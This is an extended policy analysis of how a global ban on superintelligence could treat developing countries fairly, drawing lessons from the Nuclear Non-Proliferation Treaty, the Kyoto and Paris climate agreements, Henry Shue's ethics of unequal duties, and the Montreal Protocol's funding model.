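Many officials in poorer countries fear that rich countries' worries about distant dangers will take attention and money away from development. A South Centre policy brief from May 2026 criticizes the rush of AI summits for leaving many developing countries' priorities at the margins. Abungu and colleagues partly agree, noting that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up most of these governments' attention. A small foreign ministry may have one official to cover every meeting on AI, so time spent on superintelligence leaves less for electricity or school computers.

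Yet the international agenda has been shifting from safety toward access and growth. Britain began the series of large summits with the AI Safety Summit in 2023. France held the AI Action Summit in 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. By March, 92 countries had signed the Indian summit's declaration, which endorsed seven themes. One concerned secure and trusted AI, and most of the others concerned access, skills and growth. In Geneva, governments also said far more about access than about catastrophe.

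The two aims overlap in practice. The South Centre asked for institutions that can test, evaluate and verify AI systems. A Kenyan laboratory that could do this might check whether an AI medical assistant gave sound advice in Swahili, and might also help inspect a data centre under a treaty. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting, records growing agreement that countries need this capacity as well as access.

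What governments fund shows their priorities better than their speeches do. In New Delhi, Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In July he was still preparing recommendations for the fund and asking governments to support it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Even if fully funded, it would provide less than a dollar per person in the poorer nations.

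## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: giving up a technology in return for peaceful use

In 1968 diplomats offered poorer nations a bargain over nuclear technology much like the one many of those nations now want over AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states would renounce nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would negotiate disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. MIRI borrowed from it for the draft AI treaty, and half a century of records show how well each side has kept its promises.

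### What each side promised

Five of the eleven articles in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, contain most of the bargain.

| Article | Who promises | What they promise | Check or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | States with nuclear weapons | Not to give weapons to anyone or help other states make them | None |
| II | All other members | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Inspection under Article III |
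| III | All other members | To let inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use | An inspection agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks |
| IV | All members | To exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses, with regard to the needs of poorer regions | None |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | None |

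Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. But only the states without nuclear weapons have duties that come with inspectors and a timetable. The treaty doesn't specify how much help those states should receive or when disarmament should happen.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Members would have to amend the treaty to recognize a sixth, and each of the five can veto an amendment.

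The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which members would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the members made it permanent, so the states without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let it lapse. Any member may still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

### What poorer members received

More than 180 states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, only a handful, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea, have broken that promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections. Its head, Rafael Grossi, reported in June 2025 that the agency had applied its checks in 190 states the year before (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

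The IAEA also runs the main programme of help, called technical cooperation. In 2024 the programme had €135.4 million for 151 countries and territories, including 36 of the world's least developed countries. That is about €900,000 per country, or roughly two cents per person in the developing world. It supported 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits, and more than 3,700 people attended training courses. Health and nutrition was the largest area, followed by farming, where scientists use radiation to breed hardier crops and sterilise insect pests.

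Cancer care is the clearest example of this help. Through its Rays of Hope programme, which began in Africa in 2022, the agency has provided Kenya, Malawi and Niger with linear accelerators, which treat tumours with radiation. Benin and Senegal received scanners. According to OncoDaily's *May Abdel-Wahab Reviews 2025 Achievements of IAEA Rays of Hope Network*, more than 100 countries now take part, and 18 institutions train specialists for the rest.

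Malawi has close to 20,000 new cancer cases a year, and about half of such patients would normally need radiotherapy. One accelerator treats perhaps 500 patients a year, so the country would need about twenty machines. The agency's help matters a great deal to the patients who get it, but most of those who need radiotherapy will not receive it.

Poorer countries say much the same. In statements to the IAEA's board in June 2026, the G-77 welcomed that governments had paid 99.6 per cent of the money due to the technical cooperation fund for 2025, but noted that the programme's total new resources had fallen even though more countries were asking for help (G-77, 2026). Some developing countries still have no radiotherapy. The bloc also complained that some governments delay or deny shipments of equipment and refuse visas to trainees. It wants "sufficient, assured and predictable" funding. That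 is hard to get because governments pay for projects voluntarily, while they must pay for inspections through their regular dues.

Poor countries have gained less from the right to nuclear power than from the medical help. Grossi counted 416 reactors in 31 countries, but South Africa has the only working nuclear power station in Africa. Egypt is building one, and the IAEA has reviewed the plans of Ghana, Kenya, Niger, Nigeria and Uganda, among others. The main obstacles have always been the billions of dollars a reactor costs and the large, reliable grid it needs, rather than legal restrictions.

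India and Pakistan have the most reactors of the countries that the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, and neither has ever joined the treaty. Both belong to the IAEA, which is older than the treaty, and Pakistan receives technical cooperation from it. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell India reactors and fuel. So governments did not always have to renounce the bomb to get nuclear technology, and the states that did renounce it can reasonably ask what they got in return.

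### Disarmament and the 2026 conference

The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect, about 70,000 at the peak in the mid-1980s and about 12,000 now. The reduction since the peak came more from agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War than from talks under Article VI. The last of those agreements, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*, an analysis from a British think tank, reports that all the nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons and that China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are also adding to theirs.

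Members have tried to make the promise more definite by agreeing on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point plan in 2010 (Gaillot, 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). But no institution can compel the nuclear powers to follow such plans. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only three cases went ahead, and the court dismissed those in 2016 without deciding whether the states had broken their obligations.

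Members review the treaty about every five years. In 2026 diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks and, for the third conference in a row, failed to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a line saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat chairing the conference, decided not to put the text forward.

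Both sides had a case. Grossi had reported in 2025 that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and now held more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. But two states with nuclear weapons had bombed a country that had none. Five months after the first attacks, inspectors had not checked any of the damaged sites, according to IAEA (2025).

Wilfred Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming Iran obscures the weaknesses of the draft. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove language committing them to specific action. UN Press' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists what had been removed or weakened by the final version, including passages on a successor to New START, a policy of never using nuclear weapons first,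 and keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The drafters also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely, which the other members most needed to establish after 1995.

Six countries, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers, given how much others had shown. Nearly all the other countries have kept their promises so far, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume this would continue regardless.

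### India's objection

India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the cut-off date, so it could have joined the treaty only as a state without weapons, which it refused to do. In 1998, the year India tested again, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". India objects that the treaty permanently divides the world into haves and have-nots according to when each state tested a bomb, regardless of what it has done since. China, which defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested its first bomb in 1964 and therefore counts as a lawful possessor.

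India's position is partly self-interested. India also hasn't joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids all its members to have them. Its government objects that the newer treaty lacks proper verification, but joining would also mean giving up its arsenal. Still, the complaint about unequal duties doesn't depend on India's motives, because states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept their word make it too.

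The usual reply is that states without nuclear weapons also gain security from the treaty. Brazil has less need of a bomb if it knows that Argentina isn't building one, and it benefits from Argentina's promise even if the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers break theirs. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with averting a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The nine states that have nuclear weapons today form 36 possible pairs of opponents, while 35 such states would form 595. Most of those pairs would never quarrel, but a nuclear war between any two states could darken the sky enough to ruin harvests in countries not involved.

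The figure of 30 or 40 is a guess, and American protection and the cost of a weapons programme also deterred many governments. The treaty also does not guarantee its members' security. Ukraine, for example, gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the treaty in 1994, and Russia later invaded it. Even so, a country like Malawi, which could not have afforded a bomb, gave up almost nothing and is probably safer because other countries held back. The bargain looks much worse to a country like India, which could build nuclear weapons and had a nuclear-armed rival next door.

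A ban on superintelligence would offer Malawi the same kind of protection, since a system built elsewhere could kill its people too. But Malawi would give up more. It lost no medicine or electricity by renouncing the bomb, whereas a ban on general AI might deny it better medical advice and faster growth.

### Separating the useful from the dangerous

The promise of peaceful use made sense because physicists could say roughly where peaceful use ended. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, weapons need about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the level in a sample.

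Peaceful and military nuclear technology cannot be fully separated, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for both reactors and bombs. Enriching uranium to 4 per cent, for reactor fuel, takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons, and enriching it to 20 per cent takes nine-tenths. Bombs can also be made from plutonium, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But much of the help that the treaty's poor members receive is harmless, such as linear accelerators for hospitals, which run on electricity and contain no bomb material.

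Narrow AI resembles the hospital machine, because a program that reads X-rays cannot be turned into a superintelligence. Training general AI is more like enriching uranium. Belfield (2024) compares the two in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* because both depend on a scarce input that governments can track, advanced chips for one and uranium for the other.

The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to setting a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that training computation works only as a first filter for risky models. The thresholds that campaigners and researchers suggested for strict rules ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Testing finished models can't settle which ones are dangerous, because nobody yet knows how to certify that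 a model is safe. Better training methods also keep lowering the computation a dangerous model would need, while the enrichment a bomb needs has stayed much the same since 1945.

The same ability in a general AI can also often be used for good or harm. A power station's fuel can't explode like a bomb, but a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help a thief get in. Anthropic dealt with this for Mythos by choosing who could use it. Governments could do something similar with general AI by keeping the models in monitored data centres, refusing dangerous requests and giving approved users everything else. That might be the nearest equivalent of peaceful use, but it would give poorer nations less secure access than the nuclear version does. Malawi's hospital has its accelerator in the building, whereas the owner of a data centre can cut off a user overnight.

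The dangerous part of AI may also be the most valuable. In 1968, negotiators thought the same might be true of nuclear technology, because some engineers hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. Under Article V, the nuclear powers agreed to make any such benefits available to other members as cheaply as possible, without charging for research. Nobody used the provision, because the explosions turned out to be dirty and uneconomic. A similar promise about superintelligence could be worth more than everything else in an AI treaty. If governments lifted a ban once they knew how to build superintelligence safely, somebody would then own one. Poorer nations would have far more power to negotiate that owner's obligations to them before the ban was lifted than afterwards.

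### Possessors and supervisors

India's charge would not apply directly to a ban on superintelligence. Nobody has built one, so a treaty would have no existing owners to exempt, and the United States and China would have to stop along with everyone else. In that respect, a ban would be closer to the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which bans these weapons for all its members.

Other plans for governing AI would bring the divide back. Under Belfield's plan, states could import large numbers of advanced chips only if they met agreed safeguards, while the United States and its allies ran a joint project to train the strongest models. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this unfair for the same reasons they object to the nuclear treaty. Several proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would reserve the most powerful models for a single international laboratory. Whether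 that created a similar divide would depend on who ran the laboratory and who could use its models.

A ban could instead create a class of supervisors. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over most decisions, including whether either has cheated. The nuclear system shares oversight more widely. The IAEA's board has 35 members, many of them developing countries, so governments that accept inspections also help oversee the inspectors. The bloc's complaint about equipment and visas reached the board because bloc members sit on it. However, MIRI's draft would require the two supervisors to put their own large chip clusters under monitoring, while the nuclear treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept inspections.

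Until 1995, the nuclear powers needed the other members' agreement to keep the nuclear treaty going. The others gave up that leverage when they agreed to make the treaty permanent, in return for a set of principles and a call for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which members are still arguing about. To keep similar leverage, poorer nations could ask that an AI treaty come up for renewal by all its members, perhaps every ten years. Supporters of a ban would worry that one bad vote could let dangerous training resume. They could avoid this by making the training caps permanent and putting only the council's powers to the vote, so that the two supervisors would still need the other members' consent to keep those powers.

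## Climate agreements: unequal duties and the right to development

Few poorer states could have built a nuclear weapon, so most gave up little by renouncing one. They stood to lose far more from limits on greenhouse gases. When governments began negotiating about the climate around 1990, nearly every rich country had grown rich by burning coal, oil and gas, and poor countries had no cheaper way to power their factories. Poor countries asked why they should hold back to solve a problem that others had caused. Critics of a ban on general AI ask something similar on behalf of poor countries.

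### The right to development

Poorer states could invoke the right to development in the climate talks. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. Subedi, in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, traces the idea to the Senegalese jurist Kéba M'Baye, who proposed it in 1972. The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and eight states abstaining, including Britain, Japan and West Germany. The declaration is not binding, and governments still disagree about what it requires.

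Both sides of the argument about AI could cite the UN Declaration on the Right to Development. Opponents of a ban could argue that a treaty that held back better medical AI would be an obstacle to development created by states. Supporters could point to the preamble, which treats peace and security as essential to development, and add that extinction would end development for good. Article 7 says that states should spend the resources they save through disarmament on development, particularly in developing countries. By the same reasoning, if governments saved money by ending an AI race, poorer nations would have a claim to some of it.

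The right to development has legal force in Africa under the 1981 African human rights charter. In 2010 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights applied it to the Endorois, a herding people whom Kenya had moved off their land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. The commission found that Kenya had violated their right to development by failing to consult them properly, compensate them adequately or give them a fair share of the reserve's income. Other countries could make all three complaints about a ban on general AI that two governments wrote and that gave no one else any help, though no court could hear them.

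### From Kyoto to Paris

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change made the poorer states' complaint part of international law. Its parties should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. The phrase reflects two reasons for asking more of rich countries. They caused most of the problem, as the convention's preamble acknowledges, and they can better afford to deal with it.

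The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle simply. Thirty-seven industrialised countries and the European Community accepted binding targets that would together cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level in 2008 to 2012. Other countries had no targets.

The division between the two groups soon made little sense. It was based on a list from 1992, so Qatar had no target, although it had emitted about twice as much carbon per person as the United States since 1990. China became the largest emitter in the mid-2000s. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any agreement that bound the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew in 2011. Most countries that kept their targets met them, helped by the collapse of Soviet industry, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions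 from fossil fuels were still about 50 percent higher in 2012 than in 1990.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every state makes a pledge and decides for itself what to promise. Governments must update their pledges every five years, and each update should be more ambitious than the last, as Moellendorf (2020) explains. Developed countries still have a duty to provide money, while others may contribute if they wish. Developed countries also "should" take the lead by cutting emissions across their whole economies. An earlier draft said "shall", which would have made the cuts a legal obligation. American diplomats did not expect the Senate to approve such an obligation, so they insisted on the change in the last hours of the conference.

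Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but nobody can punish a state that promises too little or breaks its promise. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees Celsius this century even if governments kept every pledge, well above the 1.5 degrees they had hoped for. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

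### Henry Shue's case for unequal duties

The philosopher Henry Shue supplied much of the ethical argument behind these differences. His *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) distinguishes emissions that meet people's vital needs from those produced for comfort or pleasure. Economists usually want to cut emissions wherever that costs least, for example by issuing a limited number of permits and letting people trade them. A Texan who wants a bigger car could then outbid a Bangladeshi farmer who needs fertiliser and cooking fuel. Shue thinks it unjust to make some people give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries, even if the total cost is lower.

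In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Shue derives the rich countries' duties from three principles that he thinks people everywhere recognise. The first is that those who gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should bear extra burdens until they have made up for it. Rich countries gained such an advantage by dumping waste into the atmosphere for free.

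Shue answers three objections to the first principle. The first is that rich countries' industries also benefited the poor, through medicines for instance. Shue replies that poor countries have mostly had to pay for those benefits, often by going into debt. The second is that early factory owners knew nothing about global warming. Shue agrees that this would make it unfair to punish them, but thinks it can still be fair to expect people to clean up a mess they made by accident. The third is that nobody should pay for what their ancestors did. Shue answers that a child born in Belgium in 1975 had far better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because of Belgium's industrial past, and that people who still benefit from that past can't refuse responsibility for the damage it caused.

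The second principle is that those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common effort. Shue illustrates it with three people who earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750. If each gives a third, the first two keep $6,000 and $2,000, but the third keeps only $600, so an equal rate can be deadly for the poorest. The principle applies even if the rich did nothing wrong.

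The third principle is that when the world has plenty, everyone should have enough for a decent life. So people who lack necessities should not have to bear the burdens of cooperating, even in a cause that also benefits them. Shue compares a poor state in climate talks to a starving person whose neighbour wants help with a leaking roof. The neighbour can't fairly expect the person to stop looking for food unless the neighbour promises to provide some.

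None of this gives poor countries permission to pollute as they like. Shue (2015), in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, rejects both a licence to develop in any manner and rich countries' denial of their historical responsibility. *The limit of climate justice* (2020) goes further in its criticism, arguing that the world can now emit so little more carbon that even emissions for basic needs do serious harm. It therefore abandons Shue's way of protecting the poor and defends exempting them from the costs of cutting emissions, even where they still need fossil fuel. In a dispute about AI, exempting poor countries from the costs of a rule could be much more useful than exempting them from the rule itself, which might be disastrous.

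### Greenhouse Development Rights

In *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (2008), Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how much each country owes that treats the right to development as belonging to people rather than countries. Anyone with an income below $7,500 a year, adjusted for local prices, owes nothing and may concentrate on escaping poverty. This threshold is about $20 a day, a quarter above the $6,000 a year that they take as the global poverty line. They first set it at $9,000, but lowered it after research in China and India on the income at which people begin to have a little money to spare. They projected that 31 per cent of the world's people would be above the new threshold in 2010, but only 1.4 per cent of people in low-income countries.

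A country's capacity is the income that its people have above the threshold:

C = sum of (y − 7,500) for everyone whose income y exceeds $7,500

Its responsibility is the carbon dioxide those same people have emitted since 1990, minus what someone on exactly $7,500 would have emitted. Few countries know how much each person emits. The technical appendix to the first edition, the Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (2007), therefore assumes that emissions within a country rise in proportion to income. Responsibility then becomes

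R = C × E / Y

where E is the country's total emissions since 1990 and Y is its yearly income. Baer and colleagues start in 1990 because people usually did not know about the harm before then, though they accept that an earlier date would be defensible and would shift more of the burden to the rich. They express R and C as shares of the world total and combine them:

obligation = aR + bC, with a = b = 0.5

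The table applies these formulas to an imaginary world with only two countries.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Population and incomes | 1 million people on $37,500 | 1 million on $17,500 and 9 million on $2,000 |
| Total income | $37.5 billion | $35.5 billion |
| Capacity | 1 million × $30,000 = $30 billion (75%) | 1 million × $10,000 = $10 billion (25%) |
| Emissions since 1990 per dollar of yearly income | 8 kg | 6 kg |
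| Responsibility | 240 million tonnes (80%) | 60 million tonnes (20%) |
| Share of the bill | 77.5% | 22.5% |

If the two countries shared the bill in proportion to total income, the poor country would pay almost half. Under the framework it pays less than a quarter, and its government could collect the whole sum from the better-off million. On a bill of $1 billion, each of those people would owe $225, and each person in the rich country would owe $775.

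Baer and colleagues calculated that the United States should bear 33 per cent of the cost in 2010 and the European Union 26 per cent. China's share would rise from 5.5 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2030 as its people grew richer, while the least developed countries' share would stay at about 0.1 per cent.

Müller and Mahadeva (2013) object that the framework doesn't account for how many poor people a country has to look after. If the poor country in the table had 18 million people on $2,000 instead of nine million, its share of the bill would stay the same, although its government would have twice as many people to lift out of poverty. They would subtract an allowance for each poor person from the country's total. With an allowance of $7,500, the deduction for nine million poor people would be $67.5 billion, far more than the country's income, so it would owe nothing.

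An example by Baer and colleagues shows that this method has a drawback too. Two imaginary countries, Fairland and Unfairland, each have a million people and an average income of $5,000. Everyone in Fairland earns the average, while in Unfairland 10,000 people earn $401,000 each and the rest earn $1,000. Their formula gives Fairland no capacity and Unfairland $3.9 billion. With the allowance of $7,500, both countries would owe nothing, and Unfairland's rich would be exempt because they had so many poor neighbours.

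The same dispute arises over AI when a government speaks for its poor. If a ban denied India's largest technology companies the chance to train a leading model, much of the loss would fall on people above the threshold. A farm worker in Bihar who missed out on a better AI medical assistant would have a stronger claim to compensation, but a payment to the Indian government would not necessarily reach that worker.

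### What rich countries have paid

No government adopted the framework, and rich countries have set the sums they promise through political bargaining. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, they set a goal of $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, from public and private sources. They did not divide it among themselves, so there was no official way to tell which of them had fallen short. Researchers have since proposed ways to set each country's share. The World Resources Institute's *Climate Finance Calculator*, for example, suggests a minimum based on past emissions and income.

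The OECD, which keeps the rich countries' tally, puts their climate finance at $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022, the first year it passed the $100 billion goal. Oxfam put the real value of the 2022 money at no more than $35 billion. The biggest difference is over loans, which make up about seven-tenths of the public money. The OECD counts them at face value even though the borrower has to pay them back. If a country borrows $100 million for 20 years at 2 per cent interest when it would otherwise have paid 5 per cent, it saves about $37 million in today's money, but the donor reports $100 million. A loan at the ordinary market rate also counts in full, though it saves the borrower nothing.

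Governments also disagree about which projects count as climate finance. Reuters found in 2023 that Japan had included a coal-fired power station in Bangladesh. When the OECD reported $62 billion for 2014, India's finance ministry said it was confident of only $2.2 billion. Critics also say that donors relabel aid they would have given anyway, such as money for roads, and that this leaves less for health. Low-income countries have received only about a tenth of climate finance, partly because lenders prefer countries that can repay.

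At the 2024 conference in Baku, governments agreed that developed countries would take the lead in mobilising at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, but the agreement only calls on everyone to raise that much. India's delegate called the deal an optical illusion. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy about as much as $220 billion did in 2024. The $300 billion can also include lending by development banks that developing countries partly own. The World Resources Institute puts the needs of emerging and developing countries other than China at about $2.4 trillion a year by 2030.

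Money for damage that has already happened has been even harder to get. Poorer countries, led by small islands, campaigned for three decades before governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for loss and damage. By 2025 governments had pledged less than $800 million to it, while common estimates of the damage run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Rich countries were willing to contribute only after the Paris conference had recorded that loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation.

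Compensating poorer nations for an AI ban might cost about as much as the new climate goal. In the International Monetary Fund researchers' high forecast, AI raises output in poorer regions by roughly 3 per cent after ten years. Low-income countries have about 600 million people with average incomes of perhaps $850, so they would lose around $14 billion in the tenth year. Lower-middle-income countries have about three billion people with average incomes of about $2,500, so they would lose around $225 billion. The total of about $240 billion is only a rough guide, since the forecast includes gains from existing models and barely covers general AI.

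The record of climate finance gives poorer nations good reason to distrust a vague promise of financial help. They could insist that an AI treaty state each donor's share, count only the subsidized part of a loan, and have someone other than the donors measure the contributions. Governments had already agreed on a fund with firmer rules to protect the ozone layer, though that cost far less.

### Why a ban can't copy Kyoto or Paris

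Unequal limits can work for the climate because warming depends on the world's total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Malawi warms the planet as much as a tonne from Germany. Malawi emits about 2 million tonnes a year from fossil fuels. If it emitted twice that for 50 years, the extra would warm the world by about a twenty-thousandth of a degree, and the United States could offset it by cutting its emissions by about 0.04 per cent. The world can therefore let Malawi grow and still meet any climate target, if other countries cut more.

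The danger from superintelligence works differently. If supporters of a ban are right, one system could be enough to kill everyone. Suppose each exempt country had a 1 per cent chance of hosting such a disaster, independently of the others. With n exempt countries the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10 per cent for ten countries and 39 per cent for fifty. The United States could not make up for this by being twice as careful at home. Even a country with no AI industry could host someone else's project.

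Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement would work as a model for the limits in an AI ban. Exemptions like Kyoto's would leave places where development could continue, and an agreement like Paris would let each government choose its own cap. Keeping half of a Paris pledge still does some good, but blocking only half of the banned training runs might do almost none.

An equal ban would at least avoid the objection that turned the US Senate against the Kyoto Protocol, since China and India would have the same limits as the United States. It would also restrict the leading countries first, which gives poorer nations a reason to accept it for now, but that reason weakens the longer the ban lasts.

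The duty to pay can still differ between countries as much as governments like, because who pays for restraint does not affect safety. Under Shue's third principle, people without enough to live on should not have to pay anything to take part. Richer members could pay poorer members' costs of carrying out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, such as running a domestic enforcement agency, without loosening any of its limits.

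Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury would also apply quite directly to computer chips. If the treaty capped world chip production, an advertising company could outbid a health ministry, much as the Texan could outbid the Bangladeshi farmer. A treaty could reserve some chips, or time on them, for clinics, schools and weather offices without making the world less safe, because inspectors could monitor those machines like any others.

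### What could replace historical responsibility

Rich countries have greater climate duties partly because their past emissions are still in the air. AI has no equivalent so far, because existing models have not caused the catastrophe that a ban would prevent, and most of the danger would end if development stopped tomorrow. Two civil society networks from the Global South still want to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI, so they need another reason why some countries should do more.

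One possible basis for unequal duties is responsibility for creating the risk. Without asking anyone else, a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, built the technology that makes a ban necessary. Shue's first principle fits this fairly well, with the costs of restraint in place of the costs of pollution. Ignorance is also a much weaker excuse for these companies than it was for Victorian mill owners, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. However, Shue's reply that poor countries paid for whatever benefits they received is less convincing here, since several companies have given away capable models. If the danger turned out not to exist, the developers would have imposed no risk, and the governments that imposed the ban would owe the compensation.

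Another possible reason to ask more of the leading companies is that a ban would preserve their advantage, whoever was to blame for the danger. Shue calls this kind of reason a no-fault principle because it does not depend on proving that someone did wrong. It would support a charge on the income that companies earn from models above the training cap, lasting only as long as the advantage did.

The simplest way to divide the costs is by ability to pay alone. This would change countries' shares little. In Baer and colleagues' calculation for 2010, high-income countries had 77.9 per cent of the world's responsibility for emissions and 76.9 per cent of its capacity to pay. America's share of the costs would fall from 33 to 30 per cent, and China's would rise slightly. Governments that agreed on each country's ability to pay could divide the costs without first agreeing on who was to blame for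 emissions.

Negotiators could also measure responsibility by computing power. If the formula used America's 75 per cent share of supercomputer power and China's 15 per cent instead of their shares of emissions, and kept the 2010 capacity figures, America would owe 52 per cent of the bill and China 10 per cent. Up-to-date income figures would raise China's share. America would probably refuse this formula, but it is a fair starting point for negotiators who think the countries racing to build general AI should pay most for stopping the race.

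### Does development need general AI?

In 1992 a poor country had good reason to see fossil fuel as a necessity. Britain, Japan and South Korea had all industrialised with it, and the alternatives were too expensive. No country has developed with the help of general AI. South Korea and China escaped mass poverty by building schools, power stations and export factories, all of which a ban would still allow. Judging by how countries have developed so far, general AI is much less like the farmer's cooking fuel than fossil fuel was.

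But the past may be a poor guide if automation closes the old route to growth, which a ban would only partly prevent. A country that can no longer attract garment factories or call centres might need highly capable AI to grow another way. The case for necessity is stronger in medicine. A child with drug-resistant malaria has a vital need for a new drug, and general AI might find one sooner.

What counts as a necessity also depends on the alternatives. In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019), Shue explains that the original distinction protected people who could afford only fossil fuel, and that clean energy can now be as cheap and accessible. Solar power became cheap partly because Germany and other rich countries subsidised early buyers and China built enormous factories. This gave poor countries a way to develop without needing an exemption. Shue still finds tension between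 protecting subsistence and making ambitious emissions cuts, and many poor countries struggle to borrow the money for solar panels and power lines.

Under a ban, narrow AI and better use of existing models might play the part that clean energy plays in climate agreements. Rich countries could pay for tuberculosis software, crop forecasts and research on neglected diseases, nearly all of which a ban would allow. The comparison is imperfect because solar electricity can replace electricity from coal, while a program that reads X-rays can't do the rest of a doctor's work. The more work narrow systems could take over, the less a poor country would lose by waiting for general AI. Rich governments could find out how much these systems can do by funding them before asking anyone to sign a ban.

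## The Montreal Protocol: a ban in which rich states paid poor ones

Governments have already banned one useful technology worldwide, and rich countries paid much of poorer countries' costs. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled insulating foam. They were cheap and nonflammable, but they drifted up to the ozone layer and destroyed ozone, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet rays. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the layer over Antarctica every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

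At first the rich countries promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members have since tightened the limits several times and added other chemicals. If they can't agree on a tighter limit, they can vote on it, and the result binds everybody. The amended text in PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can outvote the other.

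### More time for poorer countries, less trade for outsiders

Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could take each step of the phase-out ten years later than rich countries. edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs* reports that India used at most 20 grams per person in the mid-1990s. In 1990 members agreed that rich countries would end CFCs in 2000 and developing countries in 2010. Rich countries later brought their date forward from 2000 to 1996, which widened the gap to 14 years. The exemption for developing countries had an end date, unlike the one in the Kyoto Protocol.

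| Chemicals | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs | Zero from 2020 | Zero from 2030 |
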